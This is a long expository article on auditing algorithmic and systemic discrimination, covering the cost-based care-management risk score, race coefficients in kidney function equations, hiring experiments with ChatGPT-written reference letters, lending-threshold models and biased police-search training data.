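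A perfect cost model predicts both figures exactly. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more, Alice gets a nurse and Beth doesn't, because Beth would need six conditions to qualify. When two patients have the same predicted cost, the one on whom insurers spend less per condition has proportionally more conditions. Insurers spend $3,000 per condition on Alice and $2,000 on Beth, so Beth needs 1.5 times as many conditions to have the same predicted cost. At the hospital's threshold, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a ratio of about 1.26. Since their costs were roughly equal, spending per condition must have been about a fifth lower for Black patients.

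A better cost model would not have helped Beth, because the model already predicted her costs correctly. Removing race would not help her either, since her low spending last year is an input. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits this case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a programme selects. For example, distance from the nearest clinic might predict both lower spending and worse health, in which case adding it would make the cost predictions more accurate and push Beth further down the list.

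Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that the cost-based score also misjudged illness in ways that affected both races. They re-analysed synthetic records that the original researchers had generated from the hospital's data. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients whose medical histories predicted similar levels of illness. Over the whole sample, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest of the five groups, which made up a third of the sample, and too many for the other four.

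That sickest group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients' records. So part of the racial gap arose because the score underrated very sick people of both races, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick. A gap between Black and white patients also remained within the group. Comparing racial averages can't separate these two parts of the gap, although the first calls for better prediction of severe illness in general. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on the number of chronic conditions instead, they detected no error in any group. The records are synthetic and the hospital never used the score to predict a count of illnesses, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

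### Changing the label

To test whether the label caused the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
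| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% of risk scores. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, as the top 3% then accounted for 12.1% of spending, down from 16.5%. The choice of label therefore depends on what the programme is for, and can't be made by improving the model's accuracy.

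The same study reports a larger figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got it by taking the original score and repeatedly swapping a healthier white patient above the threshold for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The rise estimates how far the score was from treating equally sick people equally. People often quote it as the effect of fixing the algorithm, but none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%.

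Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, so they could have corrected the score, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the inputs and the training process the same.

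An auditor may be able to catch a label like this before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a statistical test to compare possible labels on 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the available data. The test flagged the cost labels as biased between Black and white patients but did not flag chronic conditions. The test can only compare recorded labels, so it wouldn't help an insurer that holds only bills.

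### A planned choice and an unintended result

The manufacturer chose cost deliberately, for reasonable reasons. The programmes existed partly to save money, and insurers already had complete and tidy records of spending, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The choice was also normal for the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

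Nothing suggests that anyone chose cost to keep Black patients out. The manufacturer was willing to check the result and change the label, which doesn't prove its innocence but would be odd for a company that planned to discriminate.

The spending gap came from decisions and circumstances outside the manufacturer's control. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, jobs that make it hard to attend appointments, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system rooted in past abuse. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care, which suggests that some of the gap arises during appointments.

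So the harm had two causes: the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and the manufacturer used spending as a measure of sickness. "Systemic" describes the first cause well, but an auditor who stopped there would have left the software unchanged, even though its label could be replaced without first reforming American medicine. An auditor looking for a "systematic" effort to favour white patients would have found none, and might have stopped too. Both auditors needed to read the software's specification, which named spending as the label.

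The usual tests would have missed this bias. A paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no effect, because the software did not use race as an input. An outcome comparison revealed the bias only because the researchers compared patients' health needs rather than their costs, which the model was built to predict.

### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Doctors have also used a formula that did include the patient's race. They usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex to estimate how well someone's kidneys filter blood. Older versions of the formula raised the result for Black patients, by about 16–18% according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*.

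The rule used race openly. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021 laboratory reports typically printed two values, one for patients who identified as Black and one for everyone else. He said the adjustment came from studies that had found higher creatinine in Black people's blood. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level can be a sign of kidney disease. The equation's designers were trying to make the estimate more accurate by preventing naturally high levels from being mistaken for disease.

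The adjustment did harm in combination with another rule. In the United States, a patient with advanced kidney disease can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) or below. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have identical blood results, age and sex, and the equation gives 18 for both before any adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is multiplied by 1.16, which raises it to about 20.9, so that patient cannot yet start accumulating waiting time.

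*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with chronic kidney disease and estimated their kidney function with and without the coefficient. The coefficient raised the estimates by 4.8 points on average. Without it, patients reached the transplant threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner. Near the threshold, the estimates with the coefficient were also higher than direct measurements of kidney function. An earlier study of the same cohort had found that dropping the coefficient made the estimates worse across the whole range of kidney function. The coefficient may therefore have improved the estimates on average but made them too high near the transplant threshold.

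American kidney specialists set up a task force in 2020. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and heard from patients as well as clinicians. It had to consider more than transplants, because doctors also use the estimate to set doses of medicines. A new equation without race came out in September 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, barred the old equations for its purposes on 27 July 2022.

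That did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. A second policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing to the OPTN's board. It gave kidney transplant programmes a year to check their entire waiting lists and apply for corrections. A correction backdates the patient's waiting time to when the race-free equation would have shown that they qualified. This remedy has had to use race too, since only candidates registered as Black are eligible.

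A national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had their wait times corrected between January 2023 and June 2025, gaining a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings. The researchers compared transplant rates by race before and after the policy took effect, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the increase.

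Missing laboratory records have limited the remedy. At one transplant centre, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients. Of these, 109 received a correction and 104 lacked the old records needed for one. In June 2025 an OPTN committee asked the board to require transplant programmes to document which sources they search for such records and to tell patients whether they found any.

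Designers chose both the race coefficient and the cost label deliberately, but there is no evidence that they wanted Black patients to get less care. A wait of almost two extra years for a kidney was harmful whatever they intended. An auditor who found a race coefficient in the code would know that somebody had planned to treat groups differently, but would still need the research behind it to know why.

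### Whether programmes still use cost

By late 2019, sellers and buyers of care-management software could have read that a cost label disadvantaged Black patients. Some have since moved away from cost, but others still use it. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that care-management programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, typically select 3–5% of members using scores that predict either future cost or future emergency and hospital use. It isn't clear how many use cost.

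Developers still use spending to judge newer models. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) described research in which an AI model flagged 41% of the Medicaid members who would be in the top 5% by future spending, compared with 29% for a traditional model. This is an improvement in predicting spending, but on its own it does not show whether the model finds people like Beth.

California's health department (DHCS) has designed a risk score for its Medicaid members with her problem in mind. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) describes a separate measure of underuse within the score, used to identify people with known health risks who are likely to go without recommended care, "unlike many risk models that target only high-utilizing or high-cost members". When the department published the document in July 2025, it had not yet decided how to adopt the tool.

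Sheth and colleagues tested another alternative, predicting who would benefit. A ventilated patient in a coma will cost a great deal and gain nothing from a nurse's phone call, whereas someone who has just started insulin might gain a lot. In a study of 9,266 Medicaid members in Washington State, some clinics switched from ranking patients by risk to ranking by predicted benefit. Emergency and hospital visits fell by 92 per 1,000 member-months relative to the other clinics, and the effect was similar across racial groups.

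This is promising, but the clinics were not randomly assigned, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Both groups of clinics also considered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of emergency or hospital use, so a sick person who rarely reaches a hospital could have been excluded before anyone estimated the benefit.

### Conditions that belong to places

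Race wasn't part of Beth's example. She lost out because of transport and working hours, and a white patient in the same position would lose out too.

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that audits by race or sex routinely miss this kind of disadvantage. They want auditors to measure social determinants as well, which they define by three conditions. The variable must describe a context that people share, such as a neighbourhood or an institution. Much of its variation from place to place must be due to social forces, such as public investment or institutional policy. If it is an average over a group, the group's boundary must have been drawn without reference to its members' characteristics.

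School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. An applicant's race doesn't, because it belongs to the individual. A postcode doesn't either, because it is only a label, and a government can't improve it the way it can improve the area's schools.

Under the third condition, the racial composition of a postcode area counts as a social determinant, because the post office drew the boundary to deliver letters. The racial composition of a district on the old American "redlining" maps does not, because the people who drew those maps for mortgage lending used race to set the boundaries. Where the two kinds of area overlap, the figures could be almost identical, so an auditor shouldn't put too much weight on the classification.

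Using census data from California, Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treats African American women as one group would average over that difference.

Their college admissions model has a rich region and a poor region, and applicants from an underrepresented minority are relatively concentrated in the poor one. Preparation for college depends only on the region. A selective college reserves extra places for minority applicants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college has 100 places. A proportional share would be 20 places, but the college reserves 30. It now admits 15% of minority applicants (30 of 200) and 8.75% of the rest (70 of 800).

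The model assumes that the college applies those percentages separately in each region. A majority applicant from the poor region must therefore be in the top 8.75% there, while a minority applicant from the rich region need only be in the top 15%. If the two regions are almost equally well prepared, the poor majority applicant needs the higher test score, despite having had the worse schooling. To avoid that, the rich region has to be far enough ahead. At the score the poor majority applicant needs, the share of rich-region applicants who reach it must be at least this many times the share in the poor region:

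N′k / (N(1 − k) + N′)

N is the number of minority applicants, N′ is the number of others, and k is how far the quota exceeds a proportional share. Here k is 1.5, so the answer is 1,200/700, or about 1.7. Tang and colleagues conclude, paradoxically, that quotas are more likely to create this new unfairness as the regions become more equal.

The paradox depends on the college admitting the same percentage from each region. If the college instead set a single cutoff score for each group, poor majority applicants would always face a higher cutoff than rich minority applicants, however unequal the regions were. Even then, a remedy based on race alone can pass over people with the same disadvantages. American universities can't use racial quotas anyway, because the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1978.

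For the breast cancer study, Tang and colleagues analysed about 54,000 screening records from OSF HealthCare, a hospital network with one screening guideline for all its regions. Among white women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the least and most deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. Because these women all share a race and a sex, an audit by either would have missed the gap.

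The researchers then simulated 10,000 first screenings in the poor region. The simulation produced about 1,367 early detections when women started screening at the ages recorded there, and 1,461, or 7% more, when they started at the rich region's ages. Some gain was inevitable, because women in the rich region started younger and the simulation counted any first screening before the cancer began as an early detection. Tang and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim about what delayed the screenings.

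One of the two objections they consider is that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute, so existing methods for making a model work equally well across populations can handle it. They reply that those methods take the differences between places as given, when the aim should be to find out what produces them. The objection seems largely right about measurement, since one of the measures they propose compares outcomes across levels of deprivation just as older ones compare them across races. The difference comes after measurement, when a city can act on a social determinant, for example by adding a bus route to a clinic, but has no comparable way to act on a patient's race.

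The other objection is that a causal analysis of race already includes neighbourhood and schooling, as steps between race and the outcome. Tang and colleagues reply that the effect of changing a person's race is different from the effect of giving their school more money, and that not every local condition acts through race. This reply is more convincing, and the care-management case supports it. A hospital that knew the total effect of race on spending would still not know whether to provide transport or change the way its doctors treat patients.

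Auditors who collect neighbourhood measures also create an opportunity for abuse. Tang and colleagues warn of "proxy laundering", in which an institution adopts such a measure as a legally acceptable stand-in for race. This is a form of what Barocas and Selbst called masking. Tang and colleagues recommend checking how closely the measure tracks race, recalculating it with different boundaries, and generally keeping it out of decisions about individuals.

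## Two hiring experiments that separate present bias from inherited bias

The care-management software inherited its bias from a gap in spending that other people's decisions had helped produce. Any institution that relies on records from elsewhere can inherit bias this way, so an auditor needs to know how much of a disparity the institution inherited and how much it added. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) presents a way to separate the two and applies it in two hiring experiments. The figures for both experiments come from the paper's October 2024 draft (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024).

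### Direct, total and systemic discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when a decision maker treats two people with identical files differently because of their group. The file means everything the decision maker knows about a person except the group. If A(g, s) is the decision for a member of group g whose file contains s, direct discrimination is:

A(white, s) − A(Black, s)

Total discrimination is the gap in average treatment between members of two groups who started out equally qualified, regardless of what their files show at the time of the decision. Systemic discrimination is the part of that gap that would remain if the decision maker applied the same rule to everyone. It arises because decisions made earlier or elsewhere gave equally qualified people different files.

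Let M(r, f) be the average decision when the decision maker applies the rule for group r to the files of group f, among people with the same starting qualification. Then:

total = M(white, white) − M(Black, Black)

systemic, under the white rule = M(white, white) − M(white, Black)

systemic, under the Black rule = M(Black, white) − M(Black, Black)

In either case, the rest of the total is average direct discrimination.

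Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with nurses and doctors; the figures here are invented. Nurses rate each patient's cancer risk, and doctors then decide whom to screen. The nurses rate 30% of white patients low, 40% medium and 30% high. They rate 50% of equally ill Black patients low, 30% medium and 20% high. Doctors screen white patients rated medium or high, but only those Black patients rated high. They therefore screen 70% of white patients and 20% of Black patients, a total gap of 50 percentage points.

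To find the systemic part, we have to hold the doctors to a single rule, and there are two to choose from:

| Doctors' rule | White patients screened | Black patients screened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rule (medium or high) | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Black rule (high only) | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

So the systemic part is 20 points under the white rule and 10 under the Black rule, which leaves 30 or 40 points of direct discrimination, respectively. The answers differ because a nurse's rating matters only where it changes what the doctor does. Under the white rule, patients with a low rating miss out, and the share of Black patients with a low rating is 20 points higher than the share of white patients. Under the Black rule, patients need a high rating, and the share of Black patients with a high rating is only 10 points lower.

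Each answer corresponds to a different order of repairs. If the hospital corrects the nurses' ratings and leaves the doctors alone, doctors will screen 30% of Black patients and the gap will shrink by 10 points. If it first persuades the doctors to use the white rule for everyone, correcting the ratings afterwards will close the remaining 20 points. Bohren and colleagues also offer the average of the two, which is 15 here, but no single repair would shrink the gap by 15 points.

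### Applying for a job with and without experience

Bohren and colleagues measure inherited bias with what they call an iterated audit. They run a paired test at more than one decision and measure how the result of one decision affects the next.

Their first experiment involved fictitious applications for entry-level sales jobs at five American automotive companies, including AutoZone and Napa. All the applicants had finished high school. Some had one previous job in the industry, lasting six months to two years, and the others had none. The researchers signalled race with distinctively white or Black names.

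Employers called back 25.6% of the white applicants without experience and 13.2% of the Black ones, a gap of 12.4 points, or 13.3 after adjusting for differences between cities. Among applicants with experience, the rates were 31% and 27%, a gap of 4 points. Experience raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 for white applicants. An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would have reported a fairly small gap and missed the larger one that Black applicants face when trying to get their first experience.

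The number of available jobs partly determines how much of the first gap carries over into later applications. The researchers found a median of eight local openings at these companies. They also surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for applicants without experience and 71% for applicants with it.

Suppose every inexperienced applicant applies for eight jobs and the employers decide independently. A white applicant's chance of an offer from each application is 0.256 × 0.55, or about 14%. The chance of at least one offer is:

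1 − (1 − 0.14)⁸ ≈ 70%

A Black applicant has about a 7% chance of an offer from each application, and a 45% chance of at least one offer. A 12-point gap in callbacks thus becomes a 25-point gap in who gets experience. With only one opening, that gap would be about 7 points, and with fifty, nearly everyone of either race would find a job. This explains Bohren and colleagues' finding that inherited bias matters most where the number of openings is moderate. They suggest directing help for new workers to those places.

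At the median number of openings, they report that nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. The draft's appendix on this calculation is blank, but we can roughly extend the example to a second round of eight applications. The total racial gap in the chance of getting a job is then about 20 percentage points. About 4 of those points are systemic if employers treat everyone by the rule they use for white applicants, and about 9 if they use the rule for Black applicants. Only the second figure is close to half. It is larger because employers gave more weight to experience when the applicant was Black, so a lack of experience hurts an applicant's chances more under that rule. Like the invented hospital, the experiment has no single systemic share, because the share depends on which rule is used.

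Bohren and colleagues chose the automotive industry because Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), had found especially large racial gaps in callbacks there, so "about half" is not an estimate for American employers in general either. Despite the earlier study's title, Bohren and colleagues consider that it measured direct discrimination, because it compared applications that differed only in the group signal. In the title, "systemic" referred to patterns across whole companies.

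### Reference letters written by a language model

Experience is easy to represent as present or absent, but many files contain text, which can vary in too many ways to test one at a time. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore produced complete files like those an earlier biased decision would create and showed them to people who hire.

The researchers gave ChatGPT science and engineering CVs that were identical apart from the candidate's name, and asked it to write reference letters. The letters for men and women differed in tone. ChatGPT wrote that "Matthew independently spearheaded projects", but that "Emily reliably developed and maintained software applications". The researchers then assembled three sets of applications. Set A had men's names and letters written for men. Set B had women's names and the same letters as set A, with only the names and pronouns changed. Set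 C had women's names and letters written for women.

The researchers recruited 296 managers who were hiring at the time. Each manager read four applications, rated how likely they would be to advance each candidate, and estimated an hourly wage. The managers had a reason to answer carefully because the researchers used the ratings to choose real job seekers to show them.

Comparing sets A and C gives the total discrimination, comparing A and B gives the direct part, and comparing B and C gives the systemic part. The table shows each gap as a percentage of a standard deviation, where a positive number means the gap favours men. The direct figures are the total figures minus the systemic ones.

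| Comparison | Hiring rating | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A minus C) | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Direct (A minus B) | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| Systemic (B minus C) | 26.6 | 42.7 |

The letters explain nearly all of the gap in hiring ratings and more than all of the wage gap. Managers assigned set A wages 21% higher than set C, but when the letters were the same, they assigned women slightly more than men. Neither direct gap was statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the managers favoured women.

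The experiment measures how gendered letters affect a woman's prospects, but it can't show how often referees write them. The researchers checked that ChatGPT's first letters contained the kind of gendered language found in earlier studies, then asked it for more in the same style. Some evidence suggests that human referees do something similar. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, examined a large sample of real letters for academic economists and found that women received fewer letters stressing ability and more "grindstone" letters, which stress hard work.

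Bohren and colleagues scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding. After adjusting for those scores, they found that the managers still assigned women $12.80 an hour less than men. This suggests that an auditor could check the letters for a list of suspect words, find little, and still miss letters that lower women's pay. It doesn't prove that such words are harmless, because the estimates for the separate kinds of language were very imprecise.

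### A fair decision about an unfair file

A paired test of these hiring managers would have compared sets A and B and found no significant bias. That conclusion would have been reasonable about the managers but misleading about the women's chances. Paired tests have the same limitation when software ranks applicants partly on their references. An auditor can swap the names and pronouns in a thousand applications and still not learn whether the letters undersell women, because changing the name doesn't change a letter's tone.

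The auditor also has to test the earlier step of writing the letters. That was practical here because ChatGPT wrote them, so the researchers could generate 25 for each candidate. The same test would be harder to run on human writers, since a professor is unlikely to write 25 letters about the same student under different names.

Outcome comparisons can miss inherited bias in a similar way. If earlier employers kept Black applicants from gaining experience, comparing only applicants with equal experience removes the effect of that discrimination from the results. This comparison seems fair to the current employer and is a useful test of whether it treats similar applications alike, but the result is easy to mistake for a finding that Black and white applicants had equal chances.

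*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) makes a broader version of this criticism. Audits usually examine one episode, such as a single job search or credit application, so they miss discrimination that builds up over a lifetime. They also can't easily test hiring for jobs that people find through friends, since there is no advert to answer.

If an auditor finds an inherited bias, the remedy depends on whether the applicant's file is misleading. A letter that undersells a woman gives a false impression of her, and an employer can try to correct for it. Bohren and colleagues call this informational systemic discrimination. But an applicant whom employers turned away from a first job does have less experience, and may be less productive as a result. This is technological systemic discrimination in their terms, and an employer can't make up for the missing training by reading the CV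 more generously.

A file can also mislead by containing too little. In another experiment, reported in an appendix to the draft, 199 recruiters chose between online workers after seeing their test scores. Another 501 people then decided whether to hire a worker, and saw the worker's score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. The recruiters chose women 28 points less often than men, so the second group more often had to judge women without a score. Among workers with high scores, women faced a total gap of 24 points, of which 9 were systemic. Among workers with low scores, the systemic part was 4 points in women's favour, presumably because a missing score hid a poor result. The 4-point effect was not statistically significant, but the difference between the systemic effects for high and low scorers was. An average for all women would have hidden the harm to those with high scores.

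Warning decision makers about an earlier bias may not help much. In Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), an earlier version of the same research with different experiments, hiring managers learned of a study in which Black applicants had more trouble getting past the first stage of hiring. The managers still gave lower ratings to CVs with the work histories that such discrimination would produce. Those ratings may have been reasonable if experience makes people better at the job. A laboratory test removed this possible justification by assigning people to groups at random and inflating one group's performance signals. Participants who saw the signals knew about the inflation and earned more for accurate predictions, but corrected for only some of it. A second set of participants, who saw only the first set's assessments, made no statistically significant correction.

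Noting in a model's documentation that its training data came from biased decisions is probably not enough. Someone has to correct the data or change how the institution uses it, and then measure the gap again.

### Where the system begins

Under these definitions, "systemic" describes where a bias came from relative to the decision under audit. If nurses take Black patients' symptoms less seriously when recording them, an auditor of the doctors will class the resulting bias as systemic, while an auditor of the nurses will class it as direct. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a review of economic research, makes much the same point, that the systemic part can be seen as discrimination at earlier stages of a person's life or in other areas.

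The auditor therefore has to decide how far back to look. Bohren and colleagues show how much this can matter with three hypothetical economists who study the same cancer screening. The first gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second sends patients with identical histories to the nurse first and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because the nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms and the doctors only partly correct for this. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds a much larger gap, because Black patients, whose families had less contact with doctors in the past, are less likely to know which of their relatives had cancer.

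All three are right about what they measured, but they chose different starting qualifications: the doctor's file, the history patients told the nurse, and the disease itself. Systemic discrimination is zero by definition if an auditor starts from the file, while every difference in average treatment counts as discrimination if the auditor goes back as far as possible and assumes the groups began equal.

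The health programme's software likewise looked fair when qualification was defined by cost but biased when it was defined by illness. No one could have used a statistical test to choose between the two definitions, because the choice depended on what the programme was for.

It seems sensible to draw the boundary around the decisions that somebody responsible to the auditor can change. A hospital employs its nurses and doctors, so it should examine both. It can't change how often a patient's grandmother saw a doctor in 1955, but it can stop treating a blank family history as a sign of low risk. An institution might use this boundary as an excuse. If the hospital buys risk ratings from a contractor, the nurses' bias falls outside the boundary even though nothing changes for the patients. An audit report should state the boundary and name the main decisions outside it.

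An auditor can't infer intent from any of this. Direct discrimination need not be deliberate. A manager may call back fewer Black applicants without realising it, and a paired test measures the effect of a name rather than the manager's motive. In the letters experiment, the direct discrimination came from a language model that had not been told to describe women less favourably.

Systemic discrimination can begin with a deliberate act. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971, a North Carolina company required a high school diploma for certain transfers. Bohren and colleagues class this as systemic discrimination without direct discrimination, because the company applied the requirement to both races. But North Carolina had segregated its schools by law, which was a deliberate and concerted effort. The present decision maker may also act deliberately. The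 2024 draft cites the sociologist Leon Mayhew's argument that some organisations may have accepted colour-blind rules because they knew that existing discrimination would preserve the status quo.

An auditor who takes "systemic" to mean "unplanned" could therefore miss deliberate discrimination at either end. In *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Sophia Moreau describes systemic discrimination as a pattern that contains both intended and unintended acts. She draws on the United Nations committee that monitors discrimination against women, which uses "systematic" for violations that form a persistent pattern. The committee says these violations can happen deliberately or through discriminatory laws and policies "with or without such a purpose".

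Moreau also explains why a pattern's origin can be a poor guide to its present condition. Canada's health system once had official policies of sterilising Indigenous women. Governments have repealed them, but coerced sterilisations continue. An auditor who looked only for a current policy would find none, and tracing the pattern only to the old policies would not show whom to instruct now.

### Injustice without a wrongdoer

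The economists' definition assumes that someone in the system treated similar people differently because of their group. Theories of structural injustice do not make that assumption. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that such injustice often arises where no particular person is to blame, and in 2022 Atoosa Kasirzadeh brought her account into the debate about fair algorithms. In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) built a mathematical model of lending based on a similar idea.

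Each person in the model has a probability p of repaying a loan on time. The bank lends to everyone above some threshold, without regard to group. A borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to repay in future, since a good record and a home build wealth, and a borrower who pays late becomes less likely to. A person whom the bank refuses stays the same. For a borrower, the expected change in p is:

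k × [p − c(1 − p)]

Here k is the gain from paying on time, and c is how severe the penalty for lateness is compared with that gain.

Suppose k is 5 percentage points and c is 1, so the gain and the penalty are equal. Everyone in the better-off group has a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone in the worse-off group has a 70% chance. If the bank lends to both groups, the first gains 4 points on average and the second gains 2, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. If the bank raises its threshold and lends only to the first group, the gap grows to 24. If it lends to nobody, the gap stays at 20 and both groups lose the benefit of borrowing.

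Zhang and Hosoi show that, under certain conditions, changing a common threshold will either preserve the inequality or harm the better-off group without helping the other. In this example, the bank predicts accurately and applies one rule to everyone, and a paired test would find no discrimination by the bank. An audit using Bohren and colleagues' method would also find none if it took the chance of repayment as the starting qualification.

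An auditor could extend the boundary back in time to include whatever caused the original 20-point gap. If the cause was discrimination in housing or employment, the original gap would then count as systemic. But the loans would widen the gap in the same way if it had begun with a factory closure that nobody planned around race. The extra 2 points come from a rule under which people who already have more can expect to gain more, so finding earlier discrimination would not explain them.

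Changing the consequences of the decision would help. If late payment carried no penalty (c = 0), the two groups in the example would gain 4.5 and 3.5 points, and the gap would grow to 21 points rather than 22. Zhang and Hosoi suggest making a single late payment less damaging to credit scores and making payment pauses easier to get during a crisis. In their simulations using Massachusetts mortgage data, when the penalty was smaller than the gain from paying on time, Black and white applicants both eventually became certain to repay without any further intervention.

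The simulation is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. It reassesses every applicant at each step, though rejected applicants rarely reapply so soon, and it estimates the risk of late payment from only four facts about each loan. It also ignores the possibility that if paying late cost less, some borrowers might do it more often or lenders might charge more. A bank could reject the proposal for these reasons without being prejudiced.

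*What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) proposes a definition that suits cases like this better because it focuses on the mechanisms that amplify an inequity. Reformers can "disrupt" an amplifier, or "exploit" it by introducing a correction whose benefit the mechanism then amplifies. Lower penalties for late payment would disrupt the amplifier in the lending model. At the automotive companies, a previous job raised Black applicants' callback rate by about 14 points, so a programme that placed Black school leavers in first jobs would exploit the value that employers already put on experience.

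## Police searches as training data: when biased records reverse the bias

In the hiring experiments, managers assigned lower wages to women whose letters undersold them, so the earlier bias carried forward in the same direction. A machine learning model can instead reverse the bias in its training data, contrary to the common assumption of "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of police searches. For one common way of training a model, the more biased the police were against Black people, the more the trained model favours Black people.

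### How officers choose whom to search

When an officer stops a pedestrian, the police learn whether the person was carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, only if the officer searches them. The labels are therefore selective, like a bank's repayment records, which exist only for people who received loans.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, the officer estimates the chance of finding contraband from three things. X is what the record will later show, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. U is what the officer notices but nobody records, such as how the person behaved. R is race, with 1 for Black and 0 for white. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. The officer searches if:

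E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Here c is the cost of a search, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and τ is the officer's bias. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.2, the officer searches white people whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 30% and Black people whose chance is at least 10%.

Rambachan and Roth allow the bias in this formula to come from officers' preferences, a difference in costs, or misperception, so it need not reflect hostility. An officer who enjoys harassing Black pedestrians and one who wrongly thinks they are less likely to complain could have the same τ and produce the same records.

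### Three models from the same searches

Suppose that in both groups, half the people have a 40% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 10% chance. Officers can tell the two halves apart by their behaviour, but the records don't show it, so a model has only race to go on. With the thresholds above, officers search the riskier half of white people and every Black person. A developer could then train three different models:

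| What the model predicts | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers searched the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone unsearched as clean | 20% | 25% |

The true rate of carrying contraband is 25% in both groups. The first model estimates this correctly for Black people because officers searched all of them, but it overestimates the rate for white people because its data cover only the riskier half. The second model imitates the officers' search decisions. The third model's records include every Black person who was carrying contraband, but they miss the 10% of lower-risk white people who were carrying it.

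If the police used the first model and searched everyone with a predicted chance of at least 30%, they would search every white person and no Black people. If they used the third model with a cut-off of 22%, they would do the opposite.

Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold generally in their model. Let S be 1 if officers searched the person and 0 if they didn't. For Black people with any given recorded characteristics, as the bias τ increases:

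E[Y | X, R = 1, S = 1] falls or stays the same

E[S | X, R = 1] rises or stays the same

E[Y × S | X, R = 1] rises or stays the same

They call the first result bias reversal and say the other two models inherit bias. The reversal happens because a lower threshold adds searches of people who looked less suspicious than those officers were already searching, which lowers the average rate of finds. In the other two models, a lower threshold can only add searches, and an extra search can add a find but can't remove one. The predictions for white people don't change, because τ doesn't affect their threshold.

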